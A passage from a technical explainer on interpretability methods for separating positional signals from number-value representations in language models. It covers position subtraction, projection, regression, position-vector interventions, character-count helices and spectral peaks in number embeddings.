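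This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction makes the average vector zero at every position. Any linear score therefore has the same average everywhere, which leaves a linear probe nothing to use, apart from sampling error. Position can still affect how the vectors vary around zero. Subtracting the averages from the earlier table gives:

| Numeral | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
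|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each column averages zero, but the numerals are three times as far apart at position 3 as at position 1. The interaction remains, so a nonlinear probe could predict position from it.

The rest of the model may also work poorly on the corrected vectors. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the positional vectors of the first four tokens from attention raised perplexity from 6.1 to 12.3 in the rotary model, and from 7.6 to over 1,000 in the model without position encoding. Removing the semantic vectors of the same tokens raised it only to 6.6 and 8.2, respectively. Subtracting position for a plot doesn't affect the model, but a causal test that feeds the corrected vectors back in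 could fail because the model depends on the position signal.

### Projecting out the position directions

Instead of subtracting a different vector at each position, researchers can remove every direction in which the position vectors vary. They run PCA on the position vectors, put the leading directions into the columns of a matrix $U$, and replace each recorded vector with

$$x' = x - U U^{T} x .$$

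This leaves $x'$ with no component along any of those directions. Removing these directions can be useful even for an ascending list if they come from GPT-2's weights or from separate texts. Directions taken from the list itself also include number directions.

The result depends on which positions go into the PCA. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, the first 100 positions use somewhat different directions from the rest, so three directions fitted to all 1,024 positions could miss much of the positional variation in a short list. For the list "0 1 2 3 4 5", the differences between the six position vectors span at most five directions. Removing those directions makes the position contributions identical at the input to the first layer.

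Later layers change the position signal. Yedidia found that the signal in GPT-2 small still forms a helix at layer 2, but not the same one as in the position embeddings, so subtracting the original embeddings at layer 2 would leave a position curve behind. The two helices lie in nearly the same three-dimensional space, with angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the main directions. Projecting out the three main directions of the position embeddings would therefore remove at least 97% of the variance of a curve that lay entirely in the three layer-2 directions, but position information outside those three directions would remain.

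The main drawback is that number information in the same directions disappears too. Suppose that a model represents the last digit on a circle, with the point $(\cos 36°n, \sin 36°n)$ for value $n$, and that the cosine direction is also a position direction. Projection leaves only the sine:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining coordinate | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

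The circle has become a line on which 0 coincides with 5, 1 with 4, and 2 with 3. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never separated the digits in each pair.

The balanced decomposition doesn't rule this out. Its parts are orthogonal only in the sense that their dot products average to zero over the whole grid, so they can still share directions. In the table of nine recordings, value, position and interaction all lie along one coordinate, so projecting out the position effect would delete everything.

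Whether the directions overlap in a real model has to be measured. Song and Zhong found that position and context vectors were nearly perpendicular. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that the class direction carried almost none of the effect of individual words in language models, but the overlap was still 3.9 to 13.0 times what chance would produce, and it increased with model width. Neither study tested number values. Even if position directions contain little of the information in words overall, they could contain an important part of a small number circle.

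Researchers can check for this damage by applying the same projection to numerals in a carrier sentence. The numerals all occupy the same position there, so any difference the projection removes between them came from the numerals themselves.

### Regressing on value and position together

A joint regression estimates both effects at once:

$$x = \mu + \sum_i f_i(n)\,\alpha_i + \sum_j g_j(m)\,\beta_j + \text{error} .$$

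The functions $f_i$ describe value and could be the line and circles of the generalised helix, and the functions $g_j$ describe position. Least squares finds the vectors $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ that together best fit the recorded activations, and the researcher then subtracts the position terms. Each value coefficient depends only on variation in value that the position terms can't predict.

The regression doesn't need every number to occur at every position. If 0 and 1 both occur at position 5, and 1 and 2 both occur at position 6, it can compare 0 with 2 through 1. Such comparisons assume that there is no interaction between number and position, and they fail if no chain of shared positions links the numbers. If even numbers occurred only at even positions and odd numbers only at odd positions, no analysis of the data could separate a difference between odd and even numbers from an alternating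 position signal.

The estimates also become less reliable as value and position become more correlated. With one linear term for each, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of the estimated coefficients by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. In an ascending list, the correlation is 1, so there is no unique solution.

Software may return an answer anyway, because many programs choose the solution with the smallest coefficients. Suppose that a coordinate rises by 2 from each numeral to the next in an ascending list of adjacent numerals. Such a program attributes 1 to value and 1 to position. If commas separate the numerals, position increases by two tokens at each step, and the smallest coefficients are 0.4 for value and 0.8 for position. Position now accounts for 1.6 of the rise. Its share has grown from 50% to 80% because of the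 units, although the coordinate still rises by 2. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large coefficients, has the same problem.

If the regression models position as a straight line but the true position signal is curved, the value terms can absorb some of the curvature when value and position are correlated. Giving every position its own coefficient avoids this but needs more data. With separate coefficients for every value and every position, regression on a balanced grid gives the same effects as the two-way decomposition.

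A regression on sequence position also doesn't correct for place in the list. If different amounts of filler precede "0 1 2 3 4 5", the regression can estimate an effect of sequence position, but it attributes anything the model encodes about being fourth in the list to the value 3. Adding place in the list as another term doesn't help, because it equals value plus one in every prompt.

### Changing the position vectors

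When the recordings can't separate value from position, a new run of GPT-2 can do so without changing the text. Researchers keep the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5" but change which position vector the model adds to each numeral. If they reverse the six vectors, the numeral with value $n$ enters the first layer as

$$x_n = e(n) + p_{6-n}$$

instead of $e(n) + p_{n+1}$. A curve that comes from these position vectors reverses, so 0 moves to where 5 used to be. A curve that comes from the token embeddings stays where it was. Giving all six numerals the same position vector is another option, and it makes a positional curve collapse.

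The comparison has to use the PCA directions from the original run. Running PCA again could hide the change, because a reversed curve has the same shape and the sign of each component is arbitrary.

Yedidia used a milder version of this technique to study previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and a previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Such a head might plausibly use position vectors to locate that token. To test this, Yedidia replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of neighbouring positions, so that all the tokens in a group received the same vector.

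Averaging neighbouring position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20 made little difference to the model's output, and performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. Given a prompt to copy "apple orange" exactly, the model still put "apple" first with over 99% probability. The attention patterns of three main previous-token heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4, were almost unchanged with groups of 10. The model must therefore have got the exact order from something other than the differences between neighbouring position vectors.

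Yedidia suspected that the causal mask was responsible. In a second experiment, Yedidia left the position vectors intact but prevented every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the layer-4 head. Yedidia then averaged the position signal inside the network, in groups of 10, just before the head being tested. The layer-2 head's pattern broke down, but the layer-4 head, which mostly uses information left by earlier heads, was hardly affected.

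A numeral curve could survive a change to the input position vectors for the same reason. If the curve moves or collapses, position contributed to it. If it stays, it may come from the numbers' values or from order information that attention has written into the residual stream. Yedidia's second and third experiments suggest a way to tell which, by changing attention or the position signal at the layer where the curve appears.

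The changed model also has to keep working reasonably well. Averaging neighbouring vectors is a small change, whereas shuffling all the position embeddings of GPT-2 small makes its predictions worse. If a curve disappears after a severe change, it might have depended on position only indirectly and disappeared because the rest of the computation broke down.

Rotary models have no position vectors at the input, but researchers can replace an estimated one in a later layer. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* did this to help a model without position encoding read texts longer than those in its training. At a single early layer, it replaced each vector $h_t$ with

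$$\hat h_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the average at position $t$, $\hat p_t$ is an interpolated position vector and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor slightly above 1. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, twice the training length, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.6. The model therefore used the replacement vectors much as it used its own.

The same operation could be applied to numerals by replacing the estimated vector for position 30 with the one for position 60 and checking whether the numeral's activation moves along the curve in later layers. The position vectors would have to be averaged over texts in which value doesn't follow position. The original replacement left the first four tokens unchanged because later tokens' position signals depend heavily on them. A numeral list at the start of a prompt would occupy those positions, so the test needs filler before the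 list.

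## What if the model has computed a position or a count itself?

The methods so far are for position as a property of the input, which researchers can hold fixed, vary or subtract. But models also compute positions that no embedding supplies, such as the number of characters in the current line. This count is a quantity that grows along the text, so the curve that represents it can be both positional and number-like.

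A count is how many units (characters, tokens, words) the text contains since some starting point, whereas a number value is the quantity a numeral represents. A line can be 42 characters long without containing any numeral, and right after a "42" that starts a line, the character count is only 2. Whether a model represents counts and number values in the same way is still mostly an open empirical question.

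### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's helix-like curve by studying how the model breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to estimate the current line's length, compare it with earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, without their lengths.

The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. They averaged the vectors for each count to get the curve, which lies almost entirely in six dimensions.

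A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a straight line, and in fact the model stores it along a curve.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. The first deleted the part of the vectors that lies in the curve's main directions, at one early layer. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

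The second was an edit to a single prompt with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The one numeral in that line is 13, which has nothing to do with the count.

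### How the model builds the count

The count starts from the lengths of individual tokens, which the embedding table already reflects. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the token embeddings by length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages fell roughly on a circle in the first two components. They form an ordered curve even though token length is neither a position in the text nor the value of a numeral.

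Attention heads in the first layer then use the last newline as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline, then gradually shifts its attention to recent tokens. The attention left on the newline therefore indicates how many tokens have passed, much as attention to a start marker can indicate sequence position in a rotary model. Each head shifts at a different distance from the newline, and the heads' outputs add up to the curve.

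To get from tokens to characters, the heads in effect multiply by an average length and then correct the result:

$$\text{estimated count} \approx 4 \times (\text{tokens since the newline}) + \text{correction for token length} .$$

One head, for example, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, and during them its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once the head stops attending to the newline, its output defaults to a count of about 40, or eight tokens of about five characters each. The output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35 if the recent tokens have fewer than four characters, and towards counts above 40 if they have five or more.

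Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second layer refines the first layer's estimate.

### Characters, tokens or sequence position?

The model builds the character count from the number of tokens, so the two are correlated. The curve could therefore follow sequence position, the number of tokens since the newline, or the number of characters.

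Sequence position is the easiest to rule out, because every newline resets the count while sequence position keeps growing. In a text of ten equally long lines, the correlation between a token's place in its line and its sequence position is about 0.1, so sequence position would explain about 1% of the variance in the count.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the model's measurement of line length by inserting the string "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. In code diffs, "@@" marks a starting point. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now also attended to "@@", and the predicted probability of a newline, previously 0.79, fell sharply. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. So the heads measure from a marker in the text rather than from the start of the sequence.

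Token counts and character counts are much harder to separate. Suppose token lengths average 4.5 characters, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For the mix of line widths in this study, the number of tokens since the newline would then explain about 95% of the variance in the character count, with a typical error of 7 or 8 characters. The probe does better, explaining 98.5% of the variance, and Gurnee and colleagues report a typical error of only 5 characters for a second kind of probe. But the comparison depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 1.5, token counts alone would explain about 98% of the variance.

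The plot of the curve doesn't show whether the curve follows the number of characters or the number of tokens, because each point is an average over many tokens with the same character count. Those tokens are on average about nine tokens into the line at a count of 42, and between four and five at a count of 20. Replacing $\mu_{42}$ with $\mu_{20}$ therefore changes the number of characters and the typical number of tokens together, so the edit shows that the model uses the curve but not which of the two the curve follows.

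The correction for token length is better evidence. It makes a head's output differ between two lines with the same number of tokens, which a pure token counter would not do. A crossed design would test this directly:

| | Tokens of 3 characters | Tokens of 6 characters |
|---|---|---|
| **5 tokens since the newline** | 15 characters | 30 characters |
| **10 tokens since the newline** | 30 characters | 60 characters |

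The two lines of 30 characters should land on the same point if the curve follows characters, whereas lines in the same row should land together if it follows tokens. The result might well fall in between, because the model starts from a token count and corrects it only approximately.

### Word positions in GPT-2

Models may also number the words in a sentence. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes looking for this in GPT-2 small during an afternoon of experiments with Wes Gurnee. Each prompt had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe was trained to predict whether a word was first, second and so on from the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token.

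Word lengths vary, so the token at position 23 can belong to different words in different prompts. This makes it possible to check whether the probe is only reading sequence position. Among tokens at the same position, the probe's predictions still tended towards the right word. The effect was clearest for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. Nanda suspects that models count from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop or newline, and that counting gets harder further from the anchor.

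This check doesn't fully establish a word count. Nanda notes that the data weren't balanced for position, and that the probe could have used whether the last token begins with a space. Such a token must be a whole word, since only the first token of a word has the space. Take the words that end on the third token after the opening, with all three word lengths equally likely:

| Tokens in each word so far | Share of cases | Word that ends here | Last token begins with a space |
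|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | First | No |
| 1, 2 | 19% | Second | No |
| 2, 1 | 19% | Second | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6% | Third | Yes |

A probe that reads only the position would always predict "first" and be right 56% of the time. If it also reads the space, it can predict "second" whenever there is one and be right 75% of the time, even if the model has no word count. Comparing only the first two rows would remove these cues, because position and spacing are the same in both. Nanda also didn't test whether the model uses the directions the probe found.

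A numeral's place in a list could enter its vector in the same way, and holding sequence position fixed wouldn't remove it.

### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights aren't public, so a reproduction has to use other models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and trained linear probes for the character count at every layer. These are the results at each model's best layer:

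| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of the averages in first 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 is the only model here with learned position embeddings, and these form a helix. If the count curve came from position embeddings, it should be strongest in GPT-2, yet it is the weakest. GPT-2 also predicts only 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly, depending on its size. Pythia 410M, which is much smaller than GPT-2 XL, gets 64% right. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap mainly to training data, since some models saw more text with fixed line widths than others.

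A model may not be able to use a count that a probe can read from it. The probe works slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, but the smaller model predicts only 36% of the breaks. Conversely, the Gemma 3 models predict at least 64% of the breaks correctly, although the probe does poorly on the 4B version. Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational.

Wrapping every line at 150 characters also makes it hard to tell from the curves whether the model represents the character count or the number of characters remaining. The two always add up to about 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The Haiku study avoids this by using 28 line widths.

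T-Tech's web version of the study measures how the points turn around the centre of the first two components. A straight-line fit to the angle gives a period of about 155 characters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the length of a line. This is weak evidence of a learned period, because PCA produces an arch from almost any smooth sequence, and that arch would give a similar result. If the arch's two waves are equally strong, it sweeps through 270 degrees, and the same fit gives a period of about 170. Llama's average turn of 1.94 degrees per character adds up to about 290 degrees over a line. Wrapping the text at 80 characters would show whether the period follows line length.

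### Training a model towards an ideal helix

If the helix matters for line breaking, making it more regular might improve the model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They first confirmed that the model had the curve. At layer 5, a linear probe for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Deleting those three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random ones had little or no effect.

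They then trained a small set of additional weights to move the average vector for each count $c$ towards a point on an ideal helix,

$$u_c = \Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\ \tfrac{c}{T}\Big),$$

after rotating and scaling the helix to fit the model's existing curve. The training never used the model's predictions. For comparison, they trained another set of weights in the usual way, by rewarding correct line breaks:

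| Version of the model | Variance the ideal helix captures | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 13.5 |
| Trained on the helix | 93% | 7.3 |
| Trained on line breaks | 73% | 4.6 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error. Training on line breaks reduced it further, even though the resulting helix was hardly more regular than the original, so how regular a model's helix is isn't a good measure of how well it counts. The two trained versions differed mostly in short contexts, and the gap shrank to 0.4 characters when there were five or more earlier lines.

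Todd and colleagues also copied only the helix part of the vectors from each trained model into the original, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The more regular helix therefore explains little of the improvement by itself, and training must have changed something else that contributed to it. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the vectors, or vectors from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement.

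### When would a count be numeric?

Neither an ordered curve nor compression at large values is enough to call a count numeric. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Haiku that each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. People's sense of number also becomes less precise as numbers grow, but the same could happen with any estimate that accumulates error along a line of text.

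A stronger requirement is that counts and numerals share directions, so that a probe trained on numerals also reads the count in a text with no numerals. The closest evidence is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 70B. Given a request such as "Write a 10-word sentence", three attention heads read the target length from the token "-word" and respond more strongly as the end approaches. The same heads also work when no numeral states the length. After several random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the next one will be the same length, and it stores that length at each string's closing mark.

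Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys of these heads across the two situations. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in the other whose key was most similar. The matches fell close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97 across pairs of prompt types. The keys for lengths that come from a numeral are therefore much like the keys for lengths that the model has inferred. The heads' queries, which track the current position in the string, form a similar curve. In two of the three heads, a query best matches the key for the same length.

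This comparison is observational, since nobody moved a stated length into a prompt with an inferred length to see whether the model would treat it the same way. One shared direction for size, plus a component common to all the keys, would also produce the pattern without a whole shared curve. Similarity inside an attention head can differ greatly from similarity in the residual stream. In Haiku, the vectors for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but nearly 1 after one head's weights transform them.

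A simple probe could transfer from numerals to counts merely because of a general direction for "more" or "later", so the test should also include the base-ten circles. Counts may not have these circles. The numeral "42" specifies its value exactly, but Haiku's early estimate of a count is typically off by 5 characters, so it can't reliably give the last digit. Six slowly varying components also leave little variance for circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

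The other requirement is use in arithmetic. Line breaking involves something like subtraction, since the model compares a count of 42 with a width of 50 to find that about eight characters remain. But both quantities are lengths measured in the text, and a rough answer is often good enough, so line breaking doesn't show that the model can add a count to a numeral.

Todd and colleagues' other task provides stronger evidence of a link to numerals. They trained the same Llama model on questions such as which month is four months after June, with ideal circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 as targets. The directions of these circles came from probes trained on ordinary addition. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, but fell to 28.4% when the targets lay in random directions. The model's month calculations therefore depend on directions that it also uses for numerals. For line breaking, the probes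 that defined the helix were trained on character counts, so success on that task is not evidence about numerals.

The direct test would replace the first number in an addition problem with the count part of a vector from a line without numerals. If a count of 42 replaced the 15 in "15+27=", a model that uses counts as numbers should tend towards answering 69. The reverse test would put part of a numeral's vector into a line of text and check whether the line break moves. It needs numerals with the same number of characters, because a numeral's vector also contains the character count at its place in the line. For example, "100" ends one character later than "42", even when both are single tokens at the same sequence position in otherwise identical sentences. None of these studies reports either experiment.

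## Does a helix that appears during training show that the model is learning numbers?

A helix that forms while a model trains is weak evidence that the model is learning numbers, because position vectors can form one over the same steps. Researchers follow training through checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals, and can plot the vectors of an ascending list of numerals at each one. A change from a shapeless cloud in the early plots to a helix in the later ones could come from the numbers or from the positions, since learned position vectors also start as a shapeless cloud.

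In the earlier example of eight numerals with no order, suppose the token embeddings stay fixed and only the position helix grows. The helix accounts for 14% of the variance at a tenth of its final size and 80% at half. A series of plots would show the numerals gradually falling into order along a helix, as if the model were learning their order, although the number embeddings never changed.

### Position curves before and during training

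All the circles in a sinusoidal encoding come from a fixed formula, so they exist before the first training update. A position curve can therefore appear in an ascending list of numbers at step 0, before the model has learned anything.

Learned position vectors usually start as random values. For 1,024 independent random vectors with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, the first three principal components explain a little over 1% of the variance. For the trained model's position vectors, they explain about 90%. Training therefore produces the positional helix, just as it produces number structure, so a helix that appears during training doesn't show that the model is learning numbers.

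Even an untrained rotary model can carry some information about position. If its initial weights are small, its attention is nearly uniform, so the attention on the start marker decreases at later positions. This signal may be weak compared with the token embedding.

Removing the position encoding doesn't give a position-free control either, because the model can still infer position through the causal mask. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that models without an encoding predict text worse than rotary models throughout training, and attributes this to rotary encoding making position information available earlier. A model with an encoding and one without may therefore be at different stages of development at the same training step.

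*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) contains the most direct record of a position curve forming. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and ran PCA on its 1,024 learned position vectors at six checkpoints up to step 6,400. The points gradually formed Lissajous curves, which come from plotting one wave against another. By step 6,400 the first component held 94.2% of the variance, compared with under 1% for random vectors of this size and about 61% for a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues infer that the vectors lie roughly along a line, which may be curved.

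They also set the position vectors to zero at each checkpoint and measured how much worse the model predicted text. This made almost no difference until about step 900 of 50,000. Up to then, the model was mainly learning which token tends to follow which, and that doesn't require position.

The comparison with GPT-2 is limited because this model adds its position vectors only to the queries and keys, not directly to the residual stream. In GPT-2, a curve that formed in the position table would also appear in the vector of every numeral.

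The evidence for BERT is indirect because it comes from loss curves, which don't show the shape of the vectors. BERT's training loss stalls early on and then falls steeply, and *DecBERT* (2022) suggests that the model needs the plateau to learn suitable position embeddings. Consistent with this, the plateau disappeared in a small training run with fixed sinusoidal embeddings, although the loss ended up higher than with learned ones.

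Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks both the position curve and the numeral vectors across the training checkpoints of a GPT-2-type model.

### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 without position

A smooth position curve explains only slow waves, and the experiments of Fu and colleagues indicate that position doesn't cause base-ten peaks. The peaks therefore seem a safer sign of number learning than slow waves, but they don't prove that the model has organised numbers in a usable way.

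Fu and colleagues computed spectra for number embeddings from very different systems. Besides transformers, these included recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, which read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words around it. All had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. (The pattern isn't quite universal among language models, since Kadlčík and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B deviates from it.)

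Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The transformer used rotary encoding, while the recurrent models (Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an LSTM) had no position encoding. The peaks appeared in every model. The researchers took the embeddings directly from the models' embedding tables, which contain no position signal.

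The same peaks appear without a model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text and found them in the spectrum of the counts. People write round numbers more often than others, which is probably enough to explain the peaks. Suppose that a text contains every number ending in 0 three times, every number ending in 5 twice and every other number once. These counts don't encode how to add, but apart from the constant average, their spectrum has power only at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, in the ratio 1 : 9 : 1 : 9 : 1.

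### Why a strong peak can be useless

Fu and colleagues score their probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for guessing. A guess at the remainder after division by $T$ is right $1/T$ of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T} ,$$

which they report as a percentage.

The transformer scored 85 for the last digit, meaning the probe named the digit correctly about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet scored 78. The LSTM stayed at chance, although its spectral strength for period 10 was greater than the transformer's.

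The gap comes from what a spectrum measures. Sort the $N$ numbers into $T$ groups by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ the overall average. A wave that repeats every $T$ numbers has the same height at every number in a group, and so does a wave whose period is a whole fraction of $T$. The strength of these waves therefore depends only on the group averages. If $\Phi_T$ is their total strength, then

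$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N} .$$

The rest of the spectrum gives the total scatter of the numbers around those averages, but not the directions in which they scatter.

A two-dimensional example shows why the direction of scatter matters. Suppose the even numbers are centered at $(1, 0)$ and the odd numbers at $(-1, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one coordinate and 10 in the other. If the wide scatter is in the second coordinate, a probe that reads the first coordinate makes practically no mistakes. If the wide scatter is in the first coordinate, the same probe is right only about 54% of the time, assuming the scatter is normally distributed. The spectrum is identical in both cases at every period because it adds up the strengths of all coordinates.

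To measure separability, Fu and colleagues look for the direction with the highest ratio between the variance of the group averages and the variance within groups. They prove an upper and a lower bound on this ratio for a given $\Phi_T$. The bounds differ by a factor of

$$(T-1) \times \frac{\text{largest within-group variance in any direction}}{\text{smallest within-group variance in any direction}} .$$

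For the LSTM, the fraction is 8,569, so the bounds at $T = 10$ differ by a factor of about 77,000. The LSTM's actual ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

The failure seems to come from the architecture. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four didn't help. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as transformers do, reduced the fraction to 1,048 and raised the last-digit score from chance to 39. The even-odd score rose to 85.

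The other half of the theorem, that a linear probe can't beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero, is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the values −2, 1 and 1, and three odd numbers have the values 2, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so there is no peak at period 2, yet a linear probe that labels every positive value "even" gets four of the six right. The claim does hold for logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues use, because its loss is lowest with zero feature weights when the group averages are equal.

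Their result also qualifies earlier work that inferred number structure from spectra. Zhou and colleagues found spectral peaks in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL and other models. The inference turns out to be right for GPT-2 XL, whose embeddings score 99.4 for the last digit, but the spectrum alone couldn't have established it.

### Which parts of the text create usable structure

To find out what a model needs in order to separate the digits, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the same data:

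| Change to the training data | What remains | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens in each segment | Most interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby context | 72.0 |
| One number token in each segment | Each number with its surrounding text | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | One neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | The order of numbers, but with the wrong text | 28.8 |
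| Every number token redrawn at random | The frequency of each number | About 0 |

All of these models had nearly the same peaks. In the last version, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token with a random draw that preserved how often each number appeared but made its contexts meaningless. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Frequency alone can therefore produce the spectrum, possibly because tokens of similar frequency get similar embeddings.

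The version with one number token in each segment tests whether counting sequences such as "1, 2, 3" create the structure. Attention could never connect two number tokens in this version, and the rotary positions restarted at every segment, but the probe still scored 45 for the last digit and 86 for even and odd. Swapping number sequences between documents kept counting sequences in order but put them in unrelated text, and the score was lower. Numbers therefore seem to get much of their structure from the words around them. But the mismatched text may also have given the model a misleading training signal, so the lower score doesn't measure only what counting sequences contribute.

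Separability may also help with arithmetic. During further training on addition, the model first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on the randomised text. This comparison can't show that the digit groups caused the difference, because randomising also removed all other information about numbers from the text.

In models trained only on addition, the results depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. With sums of up to nine digits, each three-digit token of the answer is the sum of two tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000. Models trained on these sums developed sharp spectral peaks, and their probes were nearly perfect. With sums below 1,000, where every number is a single token, the spectra varied with the random seed and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), and the probes stayed near chance. One of these runs still learned to add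 pairs it hadn't seen. A model can therefore learn addition without separating numbers by last digit, so a model with a flat κ curve may still have learned something about numbers.

The periods changed with the base. After training on addition in base 15, probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. After training in base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues suspect that bases 10 and 15 are easier because they split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), and 16 doesn't.

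### Structures that form at different times

As the transformer trained on ordinary text, spectral strength and probe accuracy both rose smoothly from the start, so a researcher could have tracked the spectral peaks instead of the probe accuracy without being misled. In the LSTM, tracking the peaks would have suggested that number structure was growing when the probe could detect none.

*Context Staircase* (2026) found that token embeddings follow simple statistics of the data early in training and more complex, context-dependent ones later, especially when the initial weights are small. This gives a reason to expect peaks from number frequency to appear before separable digits. Fu and colleagues don't report such a delay, but their curves might not show it, because total spectral strength combines both sources.

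The separate schedules are visible in a very small model. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, gave a transformer two-dimensional vectors, so they could plot everything without PCA. The model has one attention head, a context of eight tokens and a vocabulary of twelve (the numbers 0 to 10 and "+"). After every "+" it must output the most recent even number. Its position vectors are learned and added to the token embeddings, as in GPT-2.

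At step 0, all the points were scattered at random. Within the first few thousand of 20,000 steps, "+" moved away from the numbers. The split between even and odd numbers settled between steps 5,000 and 10,000, around the time the model began to follow the rule. The position vectors gradually formed a ladder throughout training, with the first position at the bottom and the last at the top.

Digits are only labels in this task, and any eleven symbols would work as well. The model keeps the even numbers apart, because it has to output the right one, and bunches the odd numbers together. For the input "1 3 5 7 9", the points would probably appear in numerical order along the ladder, because the position vectors would differ more than the model's representations of the odd numbers. Checkpoints would then seem to show the model learning the order of the odd numbers. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed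 a single run, so the exact timing may not carry over to another seed, let alone to a large model.

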